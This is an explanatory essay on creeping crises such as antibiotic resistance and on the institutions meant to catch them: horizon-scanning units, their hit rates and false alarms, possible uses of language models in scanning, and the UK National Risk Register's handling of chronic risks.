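# Strategic foresight and horizon scanning as institutional remedies for creeping crises

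## What creeping crises are and which bodies are meant to catch them

A creeping crisis is a threat that builds up slowly and shows warning signs, yet gets too little response from the people who could stop it. Antibiotic resistance and climate change are standard examples. To notice such threats early, governments and parliaments have created units that scan for signs of change, public lists of national risks, foresight teams in the institutions of the European Union, and parliamentary committees with a remit for the future. A government that notices a slow threat sooner has more time to deal with it, but research on creeping crises gives some reason to doubt that governments usually fail because they don't notice the threat.

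### The definition, taken through one example

The working definition comes from three crisis scholars at universities in the Netherlands and Sweden, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Their creeping crisis is a threat to values that a society widely shares, or to the systems that sustain life in it. The threat evolves over time and space, and precursor events foreshadow it. Political and public attention to it varies. Authorities deal with it only partly, or not enough. (The published text has "impartially" here, presumably a slip for "partially": a year later the authors wrote of a "partial or insufficient response".)

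*Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021) collects eight case studies, including Alina Engström's on antibiotic resistance. Resistance threatens a life-sustaining system, because when antibiotics stop working, minor infections become incurable and common operations become dangerous. Engström gives a figure of 700,000 deaths a year worldwide, projected to rise to 10 million by 2050 if governments don't act. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Return to a Pre-Antibiotic Era* gives newer estimates, for 2019, of 1.27 million deaths directly attributable to resistance and 4.95 million associated with it. The old and new figures come from different methods, so the gap between them doesn't measure how fast the problem grew, but the threat is clearly larger than the old number suggested.

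Antibiotic resistance grew into a crisis over time because bacteria kept becoming resistant while the discovery of new drugs slowed. From 1940 to 1960, chemists found new antibiotics about as fast as bacteria became resistant to the old ones. Drug companies then moved to more profitable products, and nobody discovered a new class of antibacterial drug between 1987 and 2011, while doctors and farmers went on overusing the existing ones. The crisis also spread across space. In 2007, doctors in India found a patient carrying bacteria with a gene that makes them resistant to carbapenems, a last-resort class of antibiotics. By 2010 the gene was in surface water in Indian cities, and later it was found in the High Arctic, where hardly anyone lives.

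A precursor event is a smaller incident with the same underlying cause as the larger crisis that may follow. In the early 2000s, an antibiotic-resistant strain of the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* caused scattered outbreaks in New York City, then spread through the United States and, in 2006, through Israel's hospitals. Hospital staff can contain an outbreak like this, but the overuse of antibiotics that produced the strain continues afterwards.

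Attention to antimicrobial resistance has varied by audience as well as over time. The World Health Organization passed its first resolution on it in 1998 and has kept warning about it, while newspapers covered it in bursts and most of the public still believes that antibiotics work on viruses. In *Barriers to accessing newer antibiotics*, an interview study, one interviewee could name only two infectious diseases that had ever produced real urgency, HIV and Covid-19. The interviewee explained that with resistance there is always another drug to try, even if it is a worse one. Acute emergencies can also divert attention. According to *Interventions to address antimicrobial resistance*, governments moved resources to Covid-19, which may lead to more deaths from resistant infections later.

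The remaining feature is the insufficient response. Patients, prescribers, farmers, drug companies and health ministries each have a part in the problem, but Engström finds few of them willing to take responsibility for it. Nguyen, Mayne and Taylor-Robinson (2026), in *From discovery to preparedness*, call resistance as much a failure of global governance as a biomedical challenge.

A creeping crisis starts and ends slowly, unlike a fast-burning crisis such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Boin and colleagues, it also differs from a chronic problem like poverty or congested roads because it is new and uncertain and could still mobilise a whole society. That distinction is blurry, but a bigger difficulty is that the definition combines an objective element (the potential for damage is growing) with a subjective one (people aren't treating it as a crisis). Someone has to judge that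 the response is insufficient, which is much easier in hindsight. The 2021 book acknowledges that some creeping crises simply go away and only a few do real damage. Ekengren (2026), in *Creeping crises in the Baltic Sea Region*, argues instead that they will explode if nobody acts, and adds eight strategies for getting leaders to act. The 2021 book's more cautious view is easier to defend, but it implies many false alarms, which is uncomfortable for anyone running a warning unit.

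### Why ordinary offices miss them, and what the special bodies do

Most public administrations already have people who manage risks and people who manage crises. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, explain why slow threats fit neither group. Risk managers calculate probabilities, set rules, inspect and monitor. They work with defined threats, where uncertainty is fairly low and nothing is urgent. Crisis managers take over when a risk has come true, and they face both high uncertainty and high urgency. A creeping crisis is highly uncertain but not urgent. Risk managers pass over it because they can't define it precisely or estimate its consequences, and crisis managers reject it because it hasn't crossed their threshold. Boin and Lodge want a new type of organisation to handle such threats, with its own resources to monitor them and the responsibility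 to judge when one should move to the crisis managers. They expect that officials will always be tempted to hand these threats back to the risk managers, who already have procedures.

People often confuse four related kinds of work. Risk assessment estimates how likely a defined harm is and how bad it would be. Forecasting puts a probability or a number on a specified outcome by a specified date, so that anyone can check it afterwards. Strategic foresight explores several possible futures in an organised way to inform present decisions, without predicting which will happen. Horizon scanning, one method within strategic foresight, is the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter later. Scanners hope to find weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs too thin to support a forecast.

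The antibiotic resistance gene found in one Indian patient in 2007 was a weak signal that a horizon scanner should have picked up. A risk assessor would ask how likely a large hospital outbreak is next year and how many people it would kill. The estimate of 10 million deaths by 2050 is close to a forecast, though a conditional one. Participants in a foresight exercise might imagine two futures, one in which a health service has no working antibiotics and one in which new drugs arrive but poor countries can't afford them, and then ask which decisions today would make sense in both.

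The bodies differ in what they produce and who is meant to read it. Horizon-scanning units usually sit inside a government and write briefings and reports on emerging changes for ministers and officials. A national risk register is a government's published list of serious risks, usually rated for likelihood and impact, for emergency planners, businesses and the public. Acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, are easier to rate this way than chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that wear down an economy, a community or its security and can make acute risks worse. In the European Union, foresight staff produce reports and scenarios for the people who plan and draft EU policy. A futures committee, of which Finland's is the best known, is a parliamentary committee that deals with long-term questions rather than one ministry's business. It holds hearings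 and writes reports for other members of parliament, who can then question the government.

All of this work follows five steps. Someone finds a signal, someone assesses whether it is dangerous, the assessment reaches a person or body with authority, that authority acts, and the action affects the threat. In 2020 Boin and colleagues described a shorter version, borrowed from immunology, in which institutions detect an anomaly, assess it and neutralise it without bad side effects. The shorter version does not separate getting the assessment to someone with authority from the result of what that person does. The warning-response gap, between a threat being known and anyone with authority acting on it, occurs in the middle of the five steps.

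A body can do well at one link and fail at the next. With resistant bacteria, the first three links worked well, but action fell short. European institutions set up a surveillance network in 1998 that picked up the signals, and the economist Jim O'Neill assessed the problem in a review for the British government. The problem then reached some of the highest international authorities: the G7 in 2015, a high-level meeting of the United Nations in 2016 and the G20 in 2017. The response has included national action plans and two decades of awareness campaigns, but Engström finds that the campaigns had little success and that national governments rarely respond in a meaningful way.

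### Radar for threats that experts already see

In the closing chapter of the 2021 book, Boin and colleagues make eight recommendations to governments. One is to "organize the radar" by building teams of risk analysts, intelligence experts, complexity specialists and political networkers who pursue signals across boundaries, even into unfriendly territory. They suspect that such talent is easier to find in hedge funds than in government. They also advise governments to take the concept seriously, learn how to capture and hold attention, and create a legal capacity for quick and massive intervention under democratic control. Their remaining recommendations are to treat each intervention as an experiment, avoid declaring a problem closed because one incident is over, find out how far society depends on whatever causes the threat, and be open with the public.

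One finding in the same chapter is hard to reconcile with the radar. In each of the eight cases, the authors easily identified a network of experts who understood the threat, and these networks had money and reached across borders. The cases range from resistant bacteria and climate migration to the earthquakes that gas extraction caused in the Dutch province of Groningen. The authors conclude that the real problem was a lack of political and public attention rather than a lack of knowledge.

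If that is right, a remedy based on detection targets the part of the response that already works best. A scanning unit that discovered antibiotic resistance today would only add to the many existing reports. It could still help in other ways, such as by using its access to a minister or by repeatedly pointing out that this month's outbreak and last year's have the same cause. In some cases, though, even a perfectly delivered warning might change nothing. The Dutch state earned money from the Groningen gas, and poor patients depend on cheap antibiotics. Boin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a society may collectively recognise a creeping crisis and choose to live with it, because removing the cause would cost too much in the short term. Politicians have a further reason to hold back, since whoever recognises the crisis also takes on responsibility and blame for it.

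One reason to be cautious about the finding is how the editors chose the cases. They looked for threats that were growing in plain view without a proper response, so they were likely to find experts who had seen them and unlikely to include a threat that nobody had noticed. The eight cases show that governments often fail to act on what experts know, but they can't show how often slow threats go unseen.

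The other reason is that "experts knew" covers quite different situations. In the Covid-19 case, disease modellers thought the early speed of the spread must be a measurement error, and respected experts in the Netherlands and Sweden slowed their governments down. Those were failures of assessment, the second link. Before the WannaCry cyber attack, the US National Security Agency knew of the weakness in computer operating systems that made the attack possible, but kept it secret. For everyone running a vulnerable computer, the missing link was detection.

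Horizon scanning might help where anomalies are hard to detect. According to the 2020 article, they are easy to detect in immigration and climate, and hard to detect in financial systems and in institutions that are losing their legitimacy. The complexity of financial systems hides small faults even from the people who designed and run them, so the faults can persist and spread. Threats that start far away or in another field are also hard to detect, because the people they will eventually hit aren't watching where they begin. Detection can also matter within a threat that everyone knows about. When the resistant *Klebsiella* reached Israel, the health ministry had no mechanism for spotting it, and a group of infection specialists had to start meeting and sharing data themselves.

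Institutional decline may be the clearest example of a creeping crisis. Institutions can lose authority gradually, with no outbreak to count or tremor to record, and Boin and colleagues argue that policymakers won't see a problem that nobody measures. They call for indicators, quantities that someone measures repeatedly to show whether a slow threat is growing. Such measurements have existed for decades for resistant bacteria. A body that began taking them where nobody yet does would be filling a gap at the first of the chain's five links, but it would still have to deal with the other four.

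## Scanning for early signals

A horizon-scanning unit handles the first step, finding a signal. The scanners set a scope and a time horizon, gather items, filter them, score what remains, group related items and report. At each of these six stages they choose between methods, and some of the usual choices make slow threats easier to miss.

Every British government department does some scanning. Jon Day reviewed the practice for the government in 2013. According to Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning helping policy makers in an uncertain world* (2016), the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, has since had ultimate responsibility for it, supported by a team from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. Officials who want to run a scan themselves can use the Government Office for Science's handbook, *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), which explains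 scanning and eleven other methods.

Singapore's system is more centralised. Its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme began in 2004, a year after the SARS epidemic, in the secretariat that coordinates national security. The programme gives government analysts software for collecting and sorting large amounts of text. The Centre for Strategic Futures was set up in 2009 and is now part of the Prime Minister's Office. Its small staff looks for changes that affect several ministries and trains officials in foresight.

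The best-documented scan is a yearly search for emerging issues in nature conservation, which the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland has led since 2009. The organisers publish figures for each stage.

### Setting the scope and gathering items

A scan starts from a question, and the team has to decide how broad that question should be. In an example from the Government Office for Science, a team could study the future of the car, of transport or of mobility. If it studies only the car, it will probably miss a shift to other ways of getting around, but studying mobility means far more reading.

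The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to futures thinking and foresight* sets the time horizon beyond the current parliamentary term, and the International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) sets it at more than ten years. A longer horizon leaves more time to respond, but people must wait longer to check the results. Many of the scans that people have checked are therefore fairly short-range. They include ranked lists of foreign species that may soon invade a country. *Trouble on the horizon* argues that these lists aren't horizon scans, and reserves the term for a search for political, economic, technological and legal changes that will shape future invasions.

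The Government Office for Science suggests starting with up to ten scanners from varied backgrounds. Each writes one page a week on something new, explaining what it is, how it relates to the policy area and why it might matter. They search foreign newspapers, professional journals, social media and other organisations' scans, and they keep items that seem irrelevant at first. They label each item as political, economic, social, technological, legal or environmental, so they notice if nearly everything they collect is about technology.

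The conservation scan relies on personal networks instead. Sutherland, Brotherton and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025*, describe how 32 scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted more than 600 people and then each submitted two to five issues. Experts can hear of developments before they are published, but a panel knows only what its members and their contacts know. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, admit that they have struggled to find people who understand new technologies well. An automated text search covers more material and doesn't depend on personal contacts, but it finds only what somebody has written down and returns many useless results. In Singapore's programme, software collects much of the material and analysts judge the results.

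Someone also has to choose the topics. A department can commission a scan on a question it already has, which ensures that someone wants the results. Britain's Food Standards Agency invited 300 people to say how the food system might change over ten years, and used the answers to focus its research programme for the next two. Each British Foresight project also has a set topic, such as flooding or obesity. In an open scan, the scanners follow whatever they find. This suits threats that fall between ministries, as creeping crises often do, but the results may not interest any particular department. According to *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, conservation organisations often ignore scans because the results are detached from their established priorities.

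### Filtering and scoring

The 2025 conservation scan began with 96 issues, which the organisers cut to 92 by merging duplicates. Each participant privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and its potential impact, good or bad. People tire as they work down a long list, so the organisers distributed it in three different orders. They converted each person's scores to ranks and took the median rank for each issue, which prevents one enthusiastic participant from moving an issue to the top.

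The 36 best-ranked issues then went through a second filter. If more than 55% of participants already knew of an issue, its submitter had to write a sentence explaining what was new about it. The organisers dropped one topic because earlier scans had covered it extensively, and the issue ranked 37th took its place. Participants could also argue for reinstating a lower-ranked issue, but nobody did that year. Each participant then researched up to four issues submitted by others. At a workshop, they discussed all 36, scored them again and kept the top 15. The next year's scan was similar. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 people cut 96 issues to 35 and then to 15.

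This procedure is a modified version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires anonymously. In the version the Government Office for Science recommends, 12 to 16 experts each suggest about ten issues. They then see the combined list and choose their top ten, and in a third round they rank the most popular issues. The whole process takes three to six months. Anonymity lets people disagree with a senior colleague, but it also means that someone who knows an issue is based on a mistake can't easily tell the others why. The conservation scan's mixture of private scoring and open discussion seems a sensible compromise.

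Scores in a horizon scan are opinions, even when they are anonymous. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used a method related to Delphi, acknowledges the criticism that the technique can give people unjustified confidence in subjective judgements. It responds that no data exist at this stage, and that structured methods improve group judgement and have outperformed prediction markets.

British officials are advised instead to place each item on a grid of likelihood against impact and pick perhaps four to eight for the report, mainly those that score high on both, along with some that are unlikely but would be serious. The grid is easy to explain to a minister. However, the likelihood of a weak signal is largely guesswork, and anything that scores low on both axes gets no priority. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* makes the related criticism that the British system's heavy reliance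 on robust evidence hinders the search for unknown threats. It also describes British scanning as fragmented between departments.

### Grouping and reporting

Scanners can sort items into fixed categories or let themes emerge. Fixed categories make gaps visible and allow comparison from year to year. Letting themes emerge works better for slow threats, because incidents with one underlying cause may be filed under different headings. With antibiotic resistance, for example, a hospital outbreak would be filed under social, a drug company closing its antibiotics division under economic, and a resistance gene in river water under environmental, so someone would have to connect the three to recognise the threat.

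The conservation scan does little grouping of this kind. Sutherland and Ockendon find that the most successful issues are specific, such as lionfish colonising the Atlantic, while general questions that many people have heard of are hard to respond to. Choosing specific issues helps hold a reader's attention, but it puts a threat like the decline of an institution at a disadvantage, because such a decline consists of many small changes.

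The Government Office for Science wants the report from a horizon scan to give a single clear summary of the main trends, the new changes that call for action and any recommendations. It advises scanners to plan how they will use the findings before they begin, and to involve decision-makers throughout instead of handing them a finished document. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*, the office also works with departments to turn findings into scenarios, which officials can use to test whether current policies would still work.

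### How often scans have been right

Judging a scan requires counting the warnings that came true (hits), the warnings that did not (false alarms), and the important changes the scan left out (misses). Misses are the hardest to count because someone has to search for changes that were never on the list.

*Ten Years On* reviews the 15 issues that the first conservation scan chose in 2009. The reviewers used scientific literature and news media to judge how far each had developed. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. The scan's hit rate is 73% (11 of 15) if moderate effects count as hits, and a third if only widespread effects do. Sutherland and Ockendon, who organise the scan, summarised the results generously, saying that almost all the issues had increased in importance.

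The review didn't count the issues the scans missed, although the scanning began because conservationists had missed one. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced support for biofuels, and conservationists realised much later that they had never discussed the environmental costs. A fuller test would list comparable surprises since 2009 and check how many the scans had mentioned. Media coverage is also an imperfect measure of a hit, since a widely read scan may produce some of it.

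The 2025 scan includes a shorter look back at the issues of 2015, but its purpose is to summarise those correctly identified as growing, so it can't yield a hit rate. One of the successes is also less clear than it looks. Sutherland and colleagues write that electric cars far exceeded the 2015 expectation that 2% of the world's passenger cars might be electric by 2020, but they compare this with the electric share of car sales, about 5% in 2020 and 14% in 2022. When sales are growing quickly, the electric share of new cars is higher than the share of all cars on the road, so these figures don't show how far off the expectation was.

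Invasive species provide a stronger test. In *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*, Roy, Peyton and colleagues (2014) ranked the species most likely to reach Great Britain within ten years, establish themselves and harm wildlife. Experts considered 591 species and listed 92. In *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach in predicting invasive non-native species arrival*, Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026) found that 31 of the 92 (34%) had arrived by the end of 2022. Nine of the ten highest-ranked species arrived, compared with only about a quarter of those ranked 31st or lower.

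An animal species counted as a hit if it had entered the wild, whether people brought it or it came by itself, while a plant species needed a self-sustaining population in the wild. Raccoons, a striped skunk and a snapping turtle therefore counted as hits, although none had established itself. The review did not measure harm, and only nine of the 31 species were established at the time. Authorities had eradicated a few others.

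Peyton and colleagues also looked for misses, which makes their study unusually informative. Another 112 non-native species had arrived without being on the list, so the scan had identified 22% of all arrivals. That figure understates its performance, because the experts were only trying to list harmful species. In a quick review, 24 of the 112 looked potentially harmful and another 22 were uncertain. If only the 24 count as misses, the scan identified 31 of 55 relevant arrivals, or 56%. If the uncertain species are included, the share falls to 40%.

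About two-thirds of the predicted species that arrived had turned up in Britain before without settling. Species with that history had roughly a 52% chance of arriving, compared with 23% for the others. The experts were good at ranking threats that somebody had already recorded, which is useful but quite different from spotting a change that nobody has noticed.

Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, doubt that counting the listed species that later arrive shows a scan's success. Once a species is on the list, people look for it harder and so are more likely to find it. Its arrival also does not show whether the warning prevented any damage. They want to compare outcomes with what would have happened without a scan, measuring faster eradication or avoided losses, but concede that the long-term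 monitoring this requires rarely exists.

The yellow-legged hornet, which preys on pollinating insects, shows why the comparison matters. In 2013 the experts predicted that it would arrive, and the authorities put it on an alert list, set up surveillance and asked the public to report sightings. It was first recorded in Britain in 2016 and has reappeared every year since, but early detection and rapid response have kept it from establishing itself, according to the GB Non-native Species Secretariat (2025). This is probably the best result a scan can have. If prevention had kept the hornet out entirely, the prediction would have counted as a false alarm.

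Health services scan for new drugs and devices so that they can evaluate them in time. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites a review of a long-term Delphi exercise on health care that was accurate on 14 of 18 issues (78%), again counting only issues on the list. Two other studies check scans against later official decisions. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) compares the technologies that a Spanish programme identified between 2016 and 2023 with full assessment reports. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* follows topics that English scanners sent between 2017 and 2021 to NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service should fund. These comparisons can show whether the scanners picked what the assessors went on to examine, but not whether both overlooked something important.

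These hit rates aren't comparable, since each study defines a hit differently. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* points out that, in medicine, scanners also have no agreed standard for describing how they found and selected their items. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports that the organisers of the conservation scan value scanning mostly for improving preparedness before change becomes costly, rather than for prediction. That is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which warnings to prepare for.

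### What false alarms do to a unit

Real signals are rare, so even a good unit will produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that a unit collects 100 signals, of which 5 point to real threats. It flags 80% of the real ones and only 10% of the rest. On average, the result looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No threat | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
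| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 13.5 flags, or about 30%, are correct. The unit judges nine out of ten harmless signals correctly, but harmless signals outnumber real ones 19 to 1. Catching all five real threats instead of four would raise the share of correct flags only to 34%. Halving the false alarm rate among harmless signals, from 10% to 5%, would raise it to 46%.

The minister who reads the report sees only 13 or 14 warnings, not this table, and most of those warnings come to nothing. Slow threats make this worse, because the four correct warnings may take ten years to confirm. A minister who serves for three years might see none of them confirmed and conclude that the unit always raises false alarms.

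The unit can protect its reputation by flagging less. If it were strict enough to flag only 40% of the real threats and 2% of the rest, it would issue two correct warnings and about two false ones. About half its warnings would be right, which sounds much better than 30%. But it would miss three of the five threats, and nobody would notice unless someone counted the misses.

Whether a 30% success rate is acceptable depends on the response to each warning. Following up all 13.5 flags to catch four threats means about 3.4 follow-ups per threat caught, so it is worthwhile if catching a threat early is worth more than 3.4 times the cost of one follow-up. That condition is easy to meet if a follow-up takes a month of an analyst's time, but hard to meet if it means banning a farm chemical. A unit could therefore tolerate frequent false alarms if its next step after each warning were inexpensive.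 The scanning can be inexpensive too, as Sutherland and Ockendon run theirs on at most £9,000 a year.

### Why slow trends drop out

In the calculation, the unit is equally likely to flag every real threat, but in practice it is less likely to flag a slow one, because scanners look for novelty. If someone submitted antibiotic resistance to a panel with the conservation scan's rules, nearly every expert would have heard of it. The submitter would have to say what is new this year, and could report only that the problem had grown a little, as it did the year before. If the panel had already covered it, the organisers might drop it for that reason alone.

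A slow trend can make it into a horizon scan if it suddenly speeds up. The 2025 conservation scan included Antarctic sea ice because it had reached record lows after long being thought stable, and the Thwaites glacier because new research showed it melting much faster than scientists had believed. Trends that worsen at a constant rate offer no sudden change to notice, even if they do more damage overall.

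The British method gives slow trends a better chance, because its grid scores changes on likelihood and impact, and a well-established trend may score high on both. But scanners also rate how new each change is to their organisation, and the guidance makes established trends an optional addition "for completeness", which a busy reader is likely to skip. The British government has since published a separate document on long-term problems, the Chronic Risks Analysis.

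Scanners have good reason to filter for novelty. An annual scan that kept repeating climate change and antibiotic resistance would soon lose its readers, and other bodies already work on both. But the filter removes familiar problems whether or not anyone is handling them. The Government Office for Science prompts scanners to ask whether current policies already take full account of a trend, which is a better question. If scanners gave that question as much weight as novelty, antibiotic resistance would stay on the list until the response improved.

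### Scanning with language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could take over much of the reading, translate foreign sources, merge duplicates and draft the one-page summaries. The Government Office for Science mentions AI systems only as an aid for gathering basic information, which people or software can then structure. Software still played a modest role in the 2025 conservation scan, where people supplied and judged the issues and the organisers used purpose-written code to help with the scoring.

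Gathering more items doesn't by itself make a scan more accurate. Suppose a model collects 1,000 signals instead of 100, and the extra 900 contain no real threats. With the same error rates as before, the unit would flag 4 real threats and 99.5 harmless signals, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. To get back to 9.5 false alarms, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the harmless signals instead of 10%. If the extra signals contained real threats in the same proportion as before, 30% of the flags would still be correct, but someone would have to investigate 135 flags.

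All the accuracy studies above tested human panels, so their hit rates don't apply to a language model. Testing a current model on past news is also difficult, because its training text includes what happened next. If researchers gave it the conservation news of 2009 and asked which issues would matter, it would probably pick microplastics, which have since become famous. A fair test would use a model trained only on text from before the scan, or would record a model's choices now and check them later. The testers would also need to count misses and compare the model with a human panel that had read the same material.

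Language models might help most in detecting slow threats by grouping related incidents. A model can compare this month's incidents with thousands of old ones and suggest which have a common cause, which is tedious work for people and easy to neglect when each incident looks minor. But it may also favour topics that many people already write about, because those dominate its training text. If users instruct it to look for what is new, it will discard slow trends for the same reason that human panels do.

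## Assessing slow threats in a national risk register

After a scanner finds a signal, someone has to judge how dangerous it is. Britain's main official judgement is the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified and covers the most serious risks to the country. The government has published an unclassified version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. The Cabinet Office published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. The method behind both documents suits floods, explosions and power cuts. It works poorly for harm that builds up a little every year, and the government stopped using it for such harm in 2022.

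### How a risk gets its place on the matrix

Officials choose the risks by consulting experts in government departments, the devolved administrations, universities and industry, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). They look for a representative set of risks rather than a complete list, because very different disasters can have the same consequences, and emergency planners can prepare for mass casualties or a long power cut without knowing the cause.

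The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an extract from an older internal guide that set out the register's entry requirements at the time. A risk had to be a civil emergency in law or a serious threat to national security. It also had to be a credible possibility within two years. For most risks this meant a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year, and for an attack it meant evidence that someone had both the intent and the ability to carry it out. The harm had to be large enough to make the response a major challenge. Officials put risks that fell short under review. A risk could fall short because there was too little evidence to assess it, and a weak signal would nearly always fail for that reason.

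Each risk has a lead government department, usually the one that handles the subject day to day. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes this as a clear line of accountability, because the same department assesses the risk and leads the planning, response and recovery.

The lead department then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of the risk that is still plausible. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area is flooded for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for several more. Using such a scenario for every risk prevents officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

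Next, the department estimates how likely the scenario is to happen at least once within a fixed period. The Cabinet Office's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives this period as five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, such as terrorism and cyber attacks. For accidents and hazards, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious acts, they weigh the attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. Both methods produce a percentage, which officials convert to a score from 1 to 5. The last column of this table gives the calculated chance over 25 years for each score, for a risk rated over five years whose yearly chance stays constant.

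| Likelihood score | Chance within the official period | Equivalent chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1–5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 5–23% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 23–76% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 76% |

A score of 5 starts as low as 25% because the method is for events that are fairly unlikely.

The department also rates the harm in seven areas: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international order. In the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2025), one to eight deaths score 1 for fatalities and more than 1,000 score 5. The scale for economic cost runs from millions of pounds to tens of billions. Officials combine the scores into one impact score, and panels of outside and government experts challenge the results.

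The two scores determine the risk's position on a matrix. The pandemic scenario, for example, scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and is among the most serious of the 95 entries in the 2026 edition. The matrix lets an emergency planner compare a pandemic with a burst dam in a few seconds.

### What a five-year window hides

Suppose a dam has a constant 1% chance of failing each year. Its chance of surviving five years is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so its chance of failing is 4.9% over five years and, by the same calculation, 22% over 25 years. The annual risk is the same in both cases, but the dam scores 3 for likelihood over five years and 4 over 25 years.

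The length of the assessment period matters mainly for risks that grow over time. Each likelihood band on the British scale is about five times as high as the one below it, so making the period five times longer raises most rare risks by about one band and leaves their order roughly the same.

A five-year window hides most of the difference between a stable threat and a creeping one. For example, two threats might each have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster this year. The first stays at 0.5%, while the second grows by a tenth every year, reaching 0.55% next year. Over five years, their chances of causing a disaster are 2.5% and 3.0%. Both score 3, so a reader of the matrix couldn't tell which one was getting worse. Over 25 years, the chances are 12% and 39%, for scores of 4 and 5.

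A longer window also has a problem, because someone has to guess how fast the threat will grow. If the second threat grows by 5% a year instead of 10%, its 25-year chance falls from 39% to 21%. The government's five-year window is a compromise. Until the 2022 assessment, it used two years for accidents and natural hazards as well as malicious acts. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains that the period for accidents and natural hazards was lengthened because officials could assess them with confidence further ahead. Officials kept two years for malicious acts because those threats change faster. The matrix therefore mixes two periods. An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3, but if its yearly chance stayed the same, it would have a 10% chance over five years and score 4.

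All these calculations require an event whose probability can be estimated, and a steady erosion may not contain one. The Cabinet Office's 2023 account of the method includes an estimate that antimicrobial resistance causes 7,600 deaths a year in the UK. That is more than seven times the minimum needed for a single event to get the highest fatality score. Yet resistance does not appear on the matrix, because the deaths occur one by one throughout the year and nobody declares an emergency.

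Officials once tried to describe slow threats as events. Under the older guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, the department responsible for a chronic risk, such as modern slavery, had to write its scenario as a rise or fall in the risk over a set period. This made the entry look like the others, but it gave a great deal of power to whoever chose the size of the change.

For example, suppose that 10% of infections of some type now resist the usual drug. Experts expect 15% in five years, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of two percentage points. On that forecast, the scenario "resistance passes 12%" has a 93% chance and scores 5 for likelihood, while "resistance passes 20%" has a 0.6% chance and scores 2. The higher threshold would get a higher impact score, which partly compensates, but the author still has to choose a threshold that the data don't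 determine, whereas a dam scenario is already defined by the dam's failure.

### Moving chronic risks out of the register

The 2020 register was the last to include chronic risks. The government left them out of the classified assessment it completed in 2022 and the public register it published in August 2023. The 2023 register omitted serious and organised crime, which costs the UK at least £37 billion a year, because officials had redefined it as chronic.

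The government gave two reasons for the change. First, the register's main readers are people who prepare for emergencies, and chronic risks usually require a change of policy rather than a response from the emergency services. Second, the Cabinet Office said in 2025 that estimates of probability and impact work less well for chronic risks because these risks are long-lasting and affect many systems at once.

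At first, the public had little to replace the missing entries. The 2023 edition briefly described four chronic risks, including climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and promised a new process. The January 2025 edition listed 26, but the analysis behind the list was still classified. The UK government published that analysis in July 2025 as the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed its method together. They first gathered published evidence on each risk and asked officials and academics to challenge it. They then explored how the risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or, where there were none, holding workshops. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect one another. They did not estimate how likely each risk was or score its impact.

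The entry on antimicrobial resistance, for example, gives trends, some of them encouraging. Antimicrobial use in British livestock has fallen by 59% since 2014, but people's consumption of antibiotics worldwide rose by 46% between 2000 and 2018. In England, severe resistant infections rose by 6.6% between 2020 and 2022, to nearly 58,000. Part of that rise is a return to normal after a fall during the pandemic, and a different starting year would give a different trend. Entries in the analysis also describe who is most vulnerable, give examples of measures against the risk, and separate changes that may come soon from longer-term uncertainties.

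The government suggests that an organisation pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which they combine. In its example, AI helps criminals design better ransomware while a shortage of skilled workers prevents companies from hiring enough people to defend themselves. Participants keep the most challenging scenario, imagine its consequences from one year to more than 20 years ahead, and choose three measures to work on first.

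The maps use arrows to show where one risk makes another worse or, less often, better. Counting the arrows gives a rough ranking of the risks. Challenges to international institutions directly affect more of the other risks and vulnerabilities than anything else does, since countries that don't cooperate find it harder to deal with climate change, terrorism or new technologies. Threats from hostile states have the most connections in total, including 11 to acute risks. The dominance of a few global technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. The government concludes that this risk needs its own measures, because progress on other problems won't do much to reduce it.

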